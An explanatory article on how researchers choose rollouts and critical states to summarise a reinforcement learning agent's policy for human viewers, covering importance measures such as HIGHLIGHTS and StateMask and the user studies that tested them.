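# Choosing which rollouts to show people to explain a reinforcement learning agent

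## What is being chosen, and what could make a rollout informative?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and over many attempts shifts towards behaviour that earns more reward. The trained agent is usually a neural network, and people can learn almost nothing about how it will behave from reading its weights. They learn more by watching it act, but it can produce far more behaviour than anyone will sit through, so a person or an algorithm has to pick a few examples. These examples are called a policy summary, and researchers disagree about the best rule for picking them.

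### A car, its policy and its rollouts

A self-driving car is a common example in this field. The state is the situation at one instant, including the car's speed and lane, the positions of nearby vehicles and the colour of the traffic light. An action is something the car can do from there, such as braking, holding its speed or steering left. Each action leads to a new state and a reward. The designers might give the car one point for every second of steady progress and subtract a hundred for a collision. The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the reward function and the probability of reaching each next state after a given action.

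The policy π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in the same state, while a stochastic one gives each action a probability. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action *a* in state *s* and then follows its policy. Most versions include a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, that makes later rewards count for less, so the total is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ….

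On an empty motorway, a self-driving car's Q-values might be 95 for holding speed and 94 for slowing slightly, so the choice hardly matters. If the vehicle in front brakes hard, braking might still be worth 90 while holding speed drops to −60. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) uses much the same pair of situations to introduce critical states, where the choice of action strongly affects the outcome. Several selection rules start from such gaps between Q-values. However, the Q-values are normally the agent's own learned estimates, which can be badly wrong if the agent is poorly trained.

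A rollout, or trajectory, is the record of every state and action as the policy drives the car from a start state. A segment is a short stretch of a rollout. If the policy is stochastic, or if other drivers behave unpredictably, the same start state gives a different rollout each time, so one clip of the car at a junction is a single sample of what it does there.

### The selection problem

*Agent Strategy Summarization* (Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne, 2018) gave the problem its other common name, strategy summarization. The summaries are meant for people who must choose between interchangeable systems, work alongside an agent, or decide how much autonomy to grant one. Most earlier work on explaining agents dealt with a single decision after it was made, such as why a car braked at a particular moment, whereas a summary describes in advance how the car generally drives. Other researchers had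 built tools that let users describe a situation and ask what the agent would do in it, but thinking of the right situation is hard, and these tools leave that to the user. Amir and colleagues point out that even an experienced driver may never have considered what happens when a tyre explodes on the car ahead.

Policy summaries are a small part of the research on explaining reinforcement learning. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, classify them as policy-level explanations, which describe long-term behaviour, and separate them from explanations that identify the features behind one action or influential moments in training. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed more than 250 papers with a cutoff of 2024. He counted 13 works that summarise a policy by showing sequences and 8 that do so with critical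 states, compared with 88 that build a policy people can read directly, such as a decision tree.

The standard formal statement comes from Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*. Start with execution traces, which are recordings of the agent acting. From them choose a set of segments

T = ⟨t₁, …, t_k⟩,

where each segment consists of *l* consecutive states together with the actions the agent took in them:

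t = ⟨(s_i, a_i), …, (s_{i+l−1}, a_{i+l−1})⟩.

The budget *k* is the number of segments a viewer can be asked to watch. In their experiments with a version of Pac-Man, Amir and Amir set *k* to 5 and *l* to 40, so a viewer saw 200 state-action pairs from 50 simulated games.

Amir, Doshi-Velez and Sarne (2019), in *Summarizing agent strategies*, also suggest reversing the problem by fixing a guarantee, such as that the summary covers a certain part of the state space, and then looking for the smallest summary that meets it. This minimises the viewer's time instead of treating it as a fixed limit.

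Neither version settles what makes one set of segments better than another. Selection rules differ on that, and on whether they judge segments singly or as a set. A pool of 1,000 segments contains more than eight trillion sets of five, too many to compare them all. Scoring each segment separately and keeping the top *k* takes little compute, but the five highest scorers may all show almost the same near miss. Other methods build the set one segment at a time, choosing each for what it adds to those already selected. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) uses an algorithm that generates several candidate summaries and scores each as a whole.

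The reason to show segments instead of single states, according to Amir and Amir, is that one second of a self-driving car reveals very little. A still image of a car two metres from a crosswalk could show a car that is stopping or one that is about to run somebody over. The states just before that moment supply context, and the states just after it show the result of the action. If the total viewing time is fixed, longer segments leave room for fewer of them. The 2019 framework of Amir and colleagues instead defines a summary as *k* single state-action pairs, and Huang and colleagues describe a policy by a set of individual critical states. This can be enough when a picture plus the chosen action is self-explanatory, as a chess position with the next move usually is.

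### From rollouts to a viewer

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories* (Frost, Watkins and colleagues, 2021) describes the common pipeline. Researchers train an agent, collect many rollouts, select some to show, and test whether viewers can predict the agent better after watching them. The steps after training can be divided further into generating rollouts, scoring them, selecting a few, presenting them, and testing the viewer.

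Most selection rules score and select rollouts from a given pool, so they can't show how the agent behaves in situations missing from that pool. Suppose every recorded trip of the car begins at the same depot on a dry afternoon. A scoring rule can find the tensest moment of those trips, or the five most dissimilar trips, but it can't show how the car drives on ice, because none of the trips include ice. Frost and colleagues make the same point with a small grid of connected rooms. An agent that always starts in the top-left room and walks straight to its goal never enters the top-right room, however many rollouts one collects.

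One can also intervene earlier, when generating the rollouts, by choosing where they begin. Frost and colleagues add a "Step 1.5" to the pipeline, in which a separate policy steers the agent to an exploratory start state, meaning a reachable state that the agent does not normally visit. The agent's own policy then takes over again. Both methods can be used together, by choosing unusual start states and then applying any scoring rule to the resulting rollouts.

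Choosing a situation and choosing a clip are sometimes the same choice. *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives* (Huang, Held and colleagues, 2017) defines 21,216 highway configurations, each with three lanes and one other vehicle, which differ in where that vehicle starts, how fast it goes and whether the self-driving car has to change lanes. The car's policy fixes one best trajectory for each configuration, so picking a configuration also picks the clip. This is possible when a simulator takes little compute to run and the researcher can describe the space of situations in a few parameters, and recordings from a fleet of real cars don't meet either condition.

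The way a rollout is presented can change what viewers conclude from the same footage. Video suits a car or a household robot, while Amir and colleagues expect text or charts to work better for an agent that gives investment advice. Amir and Amir removed the running score from their game clips so that viewers had to judge the play itself. Viewers' conclusions also depend on what they know about how the clips were chosen. Five near misses in a row make a car look reckless, but it looks less reckless to someone who knows they are the five closest calls in ten thousand trips. For this reason, Amir and colleagues want a summary to include some indication of how likely its states are.

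### What a selection rule has to beat

A selection rule is useful only if viewers learn more from the rollouts it picks than from rollouts picked by a simple method. Researchers use a few such methods as baselines.

The simplest method is to show the first segments the agent produces. Amir and Amir call this condition First and liken it to letting somebody watch the agent until she runs out of time. All the clips then come from the start of the run, so if the agent drives a car, five clips may all show it leaving the car park.

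Random selection draws segments uniformly from the whole trace. Frost and colleagues note that people who want to understand a policy commonly look at random rollouts. Situations appear in proportion to how often the agent meets them, so random clips are the only ones that can give a viewer an unbiased impression of how often things happen. But a small random sample will usually miss rare events. If the car does something alarming in one segment out of a thousand, five random segments have about a 0.5% chance of including it.

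A random sample can also happen to be unusually informative or uninformative, which matters when an experiment shows everyone the same one. For their 2017 driving experiments, Huang and colleagues therefore generated 1,000 random sequences, ranked them by how much an idealised learner would learn from each, and showed people the median one.

Showing one continuous rollout requires choosing only where it starts. The viewer sees how each situation leads to the next, which no set of clips can show, but she also sees every dull minute. Amir and Amir give the example of a self-driving car stuck in traffic for an hour, and add that people who face long recordings may give up early or stop paying attention. In their 2018 paper, Huang and colleagues compared showing critical states with this kind of passive watching, and in one experiment with showing no footage, only a sentence on how often the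 policy wins. The last comparison is close to ordinary life, because people offered a ride in an automated car are more likely to hear about its accident-free mileage than to see a chosen set of its manoeuvres.

### Informative for which question?

Whether a segment is informative depends on the question a viewer is trying to answer. It is informative if it moves their answer closer to the truth. Amir and colleagues hypothesize in their framework that important states may be best for a person looking for an agent's blind spots, while a person choosing between two agents may be best served by states in which they act differently. Most studies in this field test one of four questions.

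*Which agent is better?* A buyer choosing between agents would ask this. The experimenter shows summaries of two agents, both made by the same rule, and counts how often viewers pick the agent with the higher average score. Amir and Amir asked people which of two agents they would like to play on their behalf, and paid them ten cents for each right choice. If two driving agents stop at a red light in the same way, a clip of this doesn't help viewers choose between them, however important stopping at red lights may be.

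Passengers and pedestrians both want to know what the agent will do next. Researchers measure how well a viewer can predict this by the share of new situations in which the viewer names the agent's next action or picks its real continuation out of a line-up. Frost and colleagues used line-ups of three videos and Huang and colleagues used line-ups of four trajectories, so guessing would score a third and a quarter, respectively. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) adds versions in which people predict the agent's next sub-goal or its overall goal. Each version has drawbacks. The next action may be easy to guess, and it explains little about a journey of thousands of actions. There is no agreed definition of a sub-goal. To test whether people can recognise the overall goal, researchers first have to train several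 agents with different rewards.

*Will it succeed here?* A developer about to send the car onto mountain roads needs to know whether it will succeed on each kind of road. The measure is the share of start states for which the viewer correctly predicts success or failure. This is a separate skill from predicting actions, since a viewer may be sure that the car will fail on an icy bend without knowing whether it will skid or stop.

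A safety driver has to decide when to take over, and Huang and colleagues designed critical-state summaries largely with this decision in mind. The measure is how well people's decisions to take control match the states in which the policy would go wrong. Both needless and missed interventions count as errors, so a good summary should include moments that look frightening but that the car handles well. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* is about a similar decision, when to stop an agent. When a person and an agent share a task, researchers can also record the pair's score, although Gyevnar and Towers observe that a pair can do well without any explanation.

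Subjective ratings are a different kind of evidence. Viewers rate how helpful a summary was, how confident they feel, how much they trust the agent, or how well they think they understand it. Gyevnar and Towers object to the habit of declaring an explanation successful based on such ratings alone. Ratings measure opinions, can change with the wording of a question and the make-up of the sample, and don't show that an explanation helped anyone do anything better. I would give them little weight except as a measure of confidence, which matters when it doesn't match accuracy, because a person who is confidently wrong about a car is in more danger than one who is unsure.

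Huang and colleagues combined the two kinds of evidence in a single number. Viewers rated their confidence from 1 to 7, and the rating counted as positive if they had picked the right trajectory and negative if they had not.

How much a viewer learns from a segment also depends on what they believed beforehand. Someone who already assumes that the car stops for pedestrians learns nothing from watching it do so. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) criticizes rules that pick key states using only the agent's values or action probabilities, because they ignore these prior beliefs. Some methods address this by explicitly modeling the viewer.

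### Diversity and two kinds of coverage

Almost everyone agrees that a summary should be varied, but "varied" can refer to three properties. A set of clips can have one without the others.

Diversity among visited states is how much the chosen segments differ from one another. To measure this, an algorithm needs a distance, such as the Euclidean distance between two states written as lists of numbers. It then avoids segments that are too close to one already in the summary. The choice of distance determines which segments count as different. If the list includes the brightness of the sky, a clip at noon and a clip at dusk count as different even when a car does exactly the same thing in both. The algorithm can still choose only from the recorded rollouts.

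Coverage of reachable states measures how well the chosen examples cover all the states the agent could reach through some sequence of valid actions. There are usually far more of these than the agent visits. A self-driving car can reach the hard shoulder of a motorway, for example, but a well-trained one seldom goes there. Frost and colleagues aim to spread start states uniformly over the reachable set, arguing that a developer who does not know which states the agent will encounter in use has no reason to favour one region. With some knowledge of those states, a developer can favour the likely regions.

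Coverage of strategies is based on types of behaviour, while the other two are based on types of situation. Huang and colleagues grouped the car's possible trajectories into types. For example, a car merging into an occupied lane can speed up and go in ahead of the other vehicle, or slow down and go in behind it. Coverage is the number of types with at least one example in the summary. Somebody has to decide what counts as a type, which is easy for merging on a simulated highway but much harder for an agent with a large repertoire.

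A diverse set of clips doesn't necessarily cover an agent's different strategies. Five clips of a car merging behind another vehicle, each in a different city and different weather, are diverse but show only one merging strategy. Two almost identical clips from the same stretch of road may show the car merging both behind and ahead, if the other vehicle is slightly further back in the second clip. Either set could contain only states that are routine for the car.

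Authors do not keep the terms distinct. Amir and colleagues refer to coverage of the state space when describing a rule that only compares chosen states with each other. The chosen states can fully satisfy such a rule and still leave out whole regions of the reachable set. A claim of high coverage is therefore hard to assess until its author specifies which set is being covered.

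## How do critical-state methods decide which moments matter?

A critical-state method scores each state and shows viewers the states with the highest scores. The score, called state importance, depends on how much the agent's possible actions differ in value. Two 2018 papers introduced this idea to policy summaries. Together they give three formulas for the score, which can rank the same two states in opposite orders.

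### Range, gap to the mean and entropy

Amir and Amir use the range of the Q-values, meaning the difference between the best action and the worst:

I(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a).

Critical-state methods use a formula from research in which one agent teaches another. The teacher can give only so much advice, so it has to save it for moments when a wrong action would have serious consequences for the learner. Saulières traces the idea to 1996 work by Clouse.

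Huang and colleagues compare the best action with the average one, and call a state critical if the gap exceeds a threshold *t*:

max_a Q(s, a) − (1/|A|) Σ_a Q(s, a) > t,

where |A| is the number of available actions. An agent that picked its action at random would earn the mean Q-value on average, so the gap is the expected cost of one random choice.

Their other formula needs no Q-values, only the probabilities with which the policy picks each action. A state is critical if the entropy of those probabilities is below a threshold:

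H(π(·|s)) = −Σ_a π(a|s) ln π(a|s) < t.

Entropy measures how evenly the agent spreads its choices. With four actions, it ranges from 0, when the agent always picks the same one, to ln 4 (about 1.39), when all four are equally likely. The entropy formula also works directly for continuous actions such as a steering angle, whereas Huang and colleagues had to divide their simulated car's steering range into 200 separate actions to compute the gap to the mean.

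### Two states that the formulas rank differently

Suppose a self-driving car can hold its speed, slow down, move left or move right. In state 1, a lorry is alongside on the right. Holding speed is worth 10, slowing down and moving left are worth 9 each, and moving right is worth −10. In state 2, the car has reached its motorway exit. Moving right is worth 10, and the other three actions are worth 0 because they miss the exit.

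Computing an entropy also requires knowing how the agent turns Q-values into action probabilities. A softmax policy gives each action a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/τ), where the temperature τ sets how strongly the agent favours actions with high Q-values. At τ = 1, the car picks its best action 58% of the time in state 1 and more than 99.9% of the time in state 2.

| Measure | State 1: (10, 9, 9, −10) | State 2: (10, 0, 0, 0) | More critical |
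|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 20 | 10 | State 1 |
| Gap to the mean | 5.5 | 7.5 | State 2 |
| Entropy at τ = 1 (low means critical) | 0.98 nats | 0.0015 nats | State 2 |

The range is large whenever at least one action is disastrous, even if all the others are fine. A clip of state 1 shows a car driving beside a lorry, and a viewer may not notice the danger. The gap to the mean and the entropy give priority to states with only one good action. A clip of state 2 shows the car taking its exit at the last moment, which is better evidence of what the car can do. But a safety driver might care more about state 1, because the worst outcome there is worse.

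The entropy ranking also depends on the temperature. At τ = 10 the entropies are 1.23 nats for state 1 and 1.27 for state 2, so state 1 now counts as slightly more critical, even though the car's Q-values haven't changed. At the higher temperature, the policy gives similar probabilities to actions whose values differ by a point or two, but it still rarely picks an action that is 20 points worse than the best.

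### How HIGHLIGHTS builds a summary

HIGHLIGHTS, Amir and Amir's algorithm, uses the range to choose a set of clips. It runs online, which means that it decides on each state as the agent reaches it and never has to store the whole recording. This saves memory and computing time, and a developer could run it while the agent is still learning. In the Pac-Man experiments, with their five segments of 40 states from 50 games, Amir and Amir also required a gap of 50 states between choices and showed 10 states after each important one. With those settings, the algorithm works as follows:

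1. The program starts a game and lets the agent play by its own policy. It keeps a list of the latest 40 state-action pairs and drops the oldest pair when a new one arrives.
2. At every step, it computes the range of the agent's Q-values in the current state.
3. While the summary has fewer than five segments, the current state gets a place whatever its score. Once the summary is full, a state needs a higher score than the lowest one in the summary, which it then replaces. A priority queue, a data structure that keeps the lowest scorer at hand, makes this comparison quick.
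4. After choosing a state, the program lets the agent play on for 10 more steps and then saves the list of 40 pairs as the segment. The segment therefore has 29 states of lead-up, the important state, and 10 states of aftermath.
5. The program won't choose any of the next 49 states, whatever their scores, and considers the 50th. Two segments from the same game therefore never overlap.
6. When a game ends, the next one starts. After 50 games, the five segments still in the queue are the summary.

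In Pac-Man, both opportunities and dangers produce high importance scores. Pac-Man earns 10 points for an ordinary pellet and 200 for eating a ghost, which it can do for a short time after eating a power pellet. The agent's Q-values therefore spread out when a ghost is about to catch it, and also when a power pellet or an edible ghost is within reach.

The waiting period in step 5 can give a clip too low a score, because danger often builds up over several steps. Suppose the lowest score in a full summary is 12, and a ghost closes in on Pac-Man so that successive states score 13, 18, 25 and 30. The program chooses the state that scores 13 and skips the other three. They appear in the clip, since it includes the 10 steps after the chosen state, but the clip's score stays at 13. A less important moment that scores 14 in a later game can then replace it. An offline version could avoid this by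 scoring every recorded state before choosing any, and Amir and Amir say the algorithm is easy to adapt for offline use.

The six steps can select five segments that all show the same kind of escape. Amir and Amir wrote a variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, to address this, and Huang and colleagues group similar critical states before choosing which to show.

### The list of actions and the agent's own estimates

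State importance depends on which actions the designer gives the agent. Suppose the car in the example also had a fifth action, swerving into the crash barrier, worth −100 in both states. The range would then be 110 in both, so they would rank as equally important. Amir and Amir acknowledge that an agent with many possible actions will never consider the worst one, so the distance to that action isn't very meaningful.

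The gap to the mean and the entropy have the opposite problem when good actions are duplicated. If the designer splits "move right" in state 2 into ten slightly different steering angles that all reach the exit, the gap falls from 7.5 to 2.3 and the entropy at τ = 1 rises from almost nothing to 2.3 nats. By both measures the state looks much less critical, although the car still has to take the exit now or miss it. The range stays at 10. This problem matters in practice when a designer divides a continuous action into many discrete ones, as Huang and colleagues did with steering.

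Amir and Amir suggest that the variance of the Q-values could replace the range. In the original example, the variance is about 70 for state 1 and 19 for state 2, so it ranks state 1 higher, as the range does, and does not favour states with a single good action. They also suggest scoring whole trajectories instead of single states.

The Q-values may also be inaccurate, because they are the agent's own estimates. Amir and Amir warn that a weak agent may fail to recognise the states that people would consider important. The range may be especially inaccurate because it depends on the value of the worst action, which a trained agent seldom takes and so usually has little recent experience of. One remedy Amir and Amir propose is to combine the importance scores of several agents, so that it matters less if one agent misses an important state.

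Huang and colleagues think viewers should also learn what the agent misjudges. If a car treats an empty crosswalk as critical, the summary can include that moment and a passenger can spot the mistake. But if the car has never learned that red lights matter, the summary won't show one, and the passenger has to notice that it is missing. This is hard with only five or ten clips, since red lights could also be missing because other moments scored higher.

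### Entropy needs the right kind of training

Entropy separates critical states from routine ones only if the agent has learned to act randomly where its choice doesn't matter. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't encourage this. It trains the agent to maximise expected discounted reward, E[Σ_t γ^t R_t], so even a tiny advantage is enough to make the agent choose one action every time. On the empty motorway from the previous section, where holding speed was worth 95 and slowing slightly was worth 94, a car trained this way might always hold its speed. Its entropy there would be 0, the same as when it brakes to avoid a collision. Huang and colleagues point out that every state counts as critical under a policy like this.

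They therefore used maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which pays the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably. The agent maximises

E[Σ_t γ^t (R_t + α H(π(·|s_t)))],

where α sets how much the bonus counts relative to the ordinary reward. On the empty motorway, the car loses almost nothing by varying its speed, so it does so and collects the bonus. When the vehicle in front brakes, a random action would cost far more than the bonus is worth. For a softmax policy at temperature 1, the values 95 and 94 give an entropy of 0.58 nats, and the values 90 and −60 give an entropy of practically 0. Someone who receives an agent that was trained without the bonus can still compute its entropy, but a low value may mean only that the agent always breaks near-ties in the same way.

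Even with this training, Huang and colleagues found critical states based on Q-values more reliable than those based on entropy. They explain that an agent may learn to increase its entropy by exploiting features of its environment, such as action clipping. Suppose a simulator accepts steering commands from −1 to 1 and treats anything above 1 as 1. An agent that scatters its commands between 2 and 5 has high entropy, yet the car makes the same hard turn every time. Huang and colleagues could use either measure because their training method, Soft Actor-Critic, learns Q-values alongside the policy. If an agent has learned only how good each state is, they suggest estimating the Q-values by simulating one step of each action.

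### Replacing the agent's actions

A more direct way to find out whether an action matters is to change it and see what happens. Grushin, Woods and colleagues (2024), in *Criticality and Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning*, define the true criticality of a moment as the expected loss of reward if the agent acts randomly for *n* steps and then returns to its policy:

c(t, n; π) = E_π[R_γ] − E_π′(t,n)[R_γ].

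Here R_γ is the total discounted reward from time *t* onwards, and π′(t, n) is the same policy but with uniformly random actions for the *n* steps starting at *t*. To estimate the loss, a program saves the simulator's state at time *t*, lets the agent play on normally and records the reward. It then reloads the saved state, replaces the next *n* actions with random ones, returns control to the agent and records the reward. It repeats the random version many times and subtracts the average reward from the reward in the normal run.

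For *n* = 1, true criticality is closely related to the gap to the mean. If the Q-values are exactly right and the agent always picks the best action, the two are equal, so state 1 in the example has a true criticality of 5.5 and state 2 has 7.5. But true criticality uses rewards from the simulator, which a mistaken agent can't distort. Suppose the car estimates the actions in state 2 at (10, 0, 0, 0), but their actual returns are (−5, 4, 4, 4). The gap to the mean, which uses the estimates, is still 7.5. A random action would raise the expected return from −5 to 1.75, so the true criticality is −6.75. A negative value means that the agent did worse than chance. When choosing clips, it is therefore better to rank moments by absolute value, so that the agent's worst decisions don't come last.

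Larger values of *n* reveal situations that no single Q-value comparison can detect. In Pong, a table-tennis video game, the agent can correct one wrong paddle movement while the ball is far away, but ten in a row might lose the point. Measuring the loss in reward also makes the result easier to interpret. A freight company can understand an expected delay of so many hours, whereas an entropy of 0.3 nats would mean little to it.

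This accuracy takes a lot of computing. With four actions and *n* = 10, there are more than a million possible sequences, so Grushin and colleagues sample them. *Safety Margins for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a short earlier account of the method, repeats the trials until the estimate is 95% likely to be within 0.2 of the true value. Each trial also has to run long enough to reveal the consequences. Grushin and colleagues show that, if rewards are about equally likely at any time, stopping after *h* steps leaves out a fraction γ^h of the effect. With γ = 0.99, keeping that fraction below 5% takes 299 steps. A hundred trials for each of 10,000 states would then need about 300 million simulated steps, whereas a method based on Q-values only has to read them once per state. The simulator must also be able to return to a given moment, or be predictable enough to replay the episode from the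 start.

Grushin and colleagues use a measure that is quick enough to compute while an agent is running, and calibrate it against true criticality. They tested the difference between the probabilities of the agent's most and least likely actions, which earlier researchers had used to decide when to attack an agent. From many simulated examples, they worked out the loss that usually goes with each value of this measure. They then used these results to calculate a safety margin, which is the number of random actions the agent can take with high confidence that the loss will stay within a limit set by the user. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game, 47% of one agent's losses came in the 5% of moments with the smallest margins. This is about nine times as many as chance would produce, but more than half of the losses came at moments with larger margins.

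### Learning which actions can be random

Instead of running separate trials for each state, a neural network can learn where random actions do no harm. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, train a second network, the mask, to watch over the agent. At each step the mask either leaves the agent's action alone or replaces it with a random different one. Its goal is to keep the total expected reward as close as possible to what the agent earns undisturbed:

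minimise |η(π) − η(π̄)|,

where η is expected total reward, π̄ is the original agent and π is the agent with the mask. A mask that never interfered would achieve this perfectly and be useless, so Cheng and colleagues also require it to replace at least a set share of the actions. A state's importance is the probability that the trained mask leaves the agent's action alone. In Pong, the mask can randomise the paddle while the ball is flying towards the opponent, but has to let the agent play when the ball comes back.

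StateMask needs only the agent's observations and the actions it chooses, not Q-values or other access to its internals. It also needs an environment in which random actions are safe, which in practice usually means a simulator. *RICE* (2024) uses the same definition of importance but simplifies the training by giving the mask a bonus each time it replaces an action.

Cheng and colleagues compared StateMask with other methods on ten games. In 500 recorded games for each agent, they replaced the agent's actions with random ones during the stretch that each method rated most critical, then measured the change in the final reward. StateMask's choices caused the largest changes in all ten games. Part of this advantage comes from the test's design, since StateMask learns where random actions are harmless and the test measures the harm they do. In another test, the researchers attacked the agents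 at the 10% of steps that each method rated highest. The winning rate in Pong fell by 85 percentage points with StateMask's choices and by 36 with LazyMDP's. LazyMDP subtracts the average Q-value from the highest, so it resembles the gap to the mean. In the strategy game StarCraft II, the drops were 83 and 72 points, but results varied enough between runs that the difference is uncertain.

These results are weak evidence against HIGHLIGHTS. Cheng and colleagues cite both 2018 papers for a baseline called Value-max, whose choices lowered the Pong agent's winning rate by only 0.4 points. But Value-max scores a state by how much reward the agent expects from it, a formula neither paper uses. An agent driving a car towards its destination can expect a high reward while having no important choice to make. The comparison did not include the range itself, and the study's 41 human participants only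 said which highlighted moments matched their intuition.

Grushin and colleagues object more broadly that such tests can reveal false alarms but not important states the method missed, because they disturb only the states it selected. Researchers can use true criticality to check for both errors, since they can also compute it for states that scored low.

StateMask can also miss important states, because its objective depends only on total reward. If one random action loses ten points and another in the same game gains ten, the total doesn't change, and StateMask may classify both states as unimportant. Cheng and colleagues list such offsetting states as an unsolved problem.

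### Importance without a simulator

Sometimes only recordings of an agent are available, with no simulator to replay them in. *EDGE* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2021) handles this case by predicting an episode's final reward from its states and actions. A recurrent neural network reads the episode in order and turns each time step into a list of numbers. A Gaussian process, a statistical model of how related quantities vary together, then captures similarities between time steps and between episodes. Finally, a weighted sum gives the predicted reward, and its weights show how much each time step contributed.

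The replacement test that Cheng and colleagues used comes from the EDGE paper, but EDGE itself never replaces an action, so its scores measure only correlation. If a car usually sounds its horn just before a collision, the horn could help predict a low reward without causing it. Cheng and colleagues found that EDGE was less accurate than StateMask in games with long episodes. *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) needs even less information than EDGE, because its method predicts the reward from video alone, without a record of the actions. The method then masks parts of the video to find the states on which the prediction depends.

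### States where the agent fails whatever it does

A low score from any measure that compares actions can mean either that the agent is safe or that it will fail whichever action it takes next. For example, a car that has never learned to drive on ice may skid off an icy bend whatever it does next. If its Q-values are accurate, they are about −60 for every action, so the range and the gap to the mean are close to 0. True criticality is also close to 0, because random actions do no worse than the car's own. A better driver might have saved the car by braking and then steering gently, but the Q-values don't reflect this because they assume that the car follows its own policy after the next action.

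In the environments that researchers use, an agent can easily reach a state where every action leads to failure. Critical-state methods can miss such states because the choice of action makes little difference there. The simulated car of Huang and colleagues could steer but not brake, and they note that it often met situations in which a crash was inevitable. A summary might show the last moment at which steering could still have helped, if that moment scored high enough. If failure is inevitable from the start of a rollout, there is no such moment to show. A developer looking for these failures would do better to rank states by low expected reward, or to run the agent from a situation of concern, such as a bend in the road, and watch.

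## Do critical states help people judge an agent?

In 2018, Amir and Amir tested HIGHLIGHTS by asking people to choose between agents. They trained three Pac-Man agents for 200, 400 and 2,000 games. The agents averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, so one agent in each pair was clearly better. Forty participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a paid-task website, watched summaries of two agents side by side and picked the one they wanted to play on their behalf, with a bonus for each right choice. Each person compared all three pairs once with HIGHLIGHTS clips, once with the first clips of a run and once with random clips, making nine choices in total.

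Participants were more likely to choose the better agent with HIGHLIGHTS than with either baseline. Amir and Amir give the size of the effect as an odds ratio. The odds of a right choice are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, and the odds ratio divides the odds under one kind of summary by the odds under another. It was 12.09 for HIGHLIGHTS against the first clips, and 2.38 against random clips. If random clips led people to the right agent 60% of the time, for example, an odds ratio of 2.38 would mean that HIGHLIGHTS did so 78% of the time. (For the comparison with random clips, Amir and Amir print p = 0.001, but their chi-square of 6.93 would give about 0.008, so the odds ratio is the safer figure to quote.)

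HIGHLIGHTS had a significant advantage over random clips for only one pair of agents, the 400-episode agent and the 2,000-episode agent. Amir and Amir think the two weaker agents play so similarly that no summary helps much, while the best and worst differ so much that random clips are enough. With 40 participants, though, the experiment could have missed a smaller benefit. In a second experiment with 48 new participants, HIGHLIGHTS beat random clips for all three pairs.

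### Why the first clips misled people

Viewers shown the first clips did worst on what should have been the easiest choice, between the 200-episode agent and the 2,000-episode agent. Amir and Amir suspect that the best agent took more risks early in the game and that viewers mistook this for bad play. One participant expected the best agent's "risky turns" to end its game before the weaker agent's. Those risks were worthwhile because the best agent could escape ghosts and reach the power pellets that let it eat them, but its opening clips did not show these skills.

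The odds ratio of 12.09 therefore reflects these particular opening clips as much as it reflects HIGHLIGHTS. Each agent had one set of first clips, whereas different participants could see different random clips, so an unlucky random set affected the results less. The ratio of 2.38 better indicates how much choosing important moments helps.

Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. When they compared the 400-episode and 2,000-episode agents, they were more accurate with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but no more confident. For the other two pairs of agents, accuracy did not differ significantly, but participants were more confident with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair and with random clips for the other. Amir and Amir give both pairs the same label, so it isn't clear which is which. Amir and Amir suggest that people may think a short summary is sufficient because they don't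 know what it leaves out.

Participants also rated which of two summaries of the same agent was more helpful. They preferred HIGHLIGHTS on average, but the preference was significant only for the best agent. Amir and Amir suggest two reasons: a good agent has more skills to show, and a poorly trained agent has less accurate Q-values, so HIGHLIGHTS may choose the wrong moments. If the second reason is right, these summaries are least reliable for poorly trained agents, which most need checking.

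### Later tests of HIGHLIGHTS

In *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2021), Huber, Weitz and colleagues gave 133 participants a similar choice between Pac-Man agents. These agents were neural networks that played from the pixels on the screen, whereas the 2018 agents used seven hand-designed features. One was trained on the ordinary score, another was rewarded only for eating power pills, and a third lost extra points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants who saw summaries from HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, the variant that avoids similar clips, picked the better agent significantly more often than those who saw randomly sampled states.

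This is a partial replication, because the summaries combined importance with diversity and used a different importance score. Huber and colleagues replaced the gap between the highest and lowest Q-values with the gap between the highest and second-highest. Their version of Pac-Man has nine actions, some of which do the same thing in many states. Two of the three agents clearly neglected certain actions, so the lowest Q-value could be almost arbitrary. The study supports showing important and varied moments, but it did not test the original formula.

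*Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Septon, Huber and colleagues, 2022) did use the original range, in a highway driving simulator. Participants judged an agent's priorities instead of which agent was better. For example, they had to say whether a car gave priority to speed or to staying in the right-hand lane. HIGHLIGHTS summaries helped no more than randomly sampled states. In a second experiment, with Pac-Man, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV combined with the gap to the second-best action did help (p = 0.002). Septon and colleagues suspect that the highway simulator allows too few kinds of behaviour for the choice of clips to matter. The formula could also be part of the reason, since it changed along with the environment.

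Ofra Amir, who co-wrote the HIGHLIGHTS paper, is also a co-author of both later studies. Neither is a fully independent check.

### Can viewers spot an error in a set of critical states?

Huang and colleagues describe three kinds of error that a set of critical states can reveal. In a *false positive*, the policy treats a state as critical but a knowledgeable viewer does not, as when a car's policy strongly favors slowing down despite plenty of room ahead. In a *false negative*, the viewer considers a state critical but the policy does not, as when a car that has never learned to stop at red lights reaches one. In the third kind, both treat the state as critical, but the policy chooses the wrong action.

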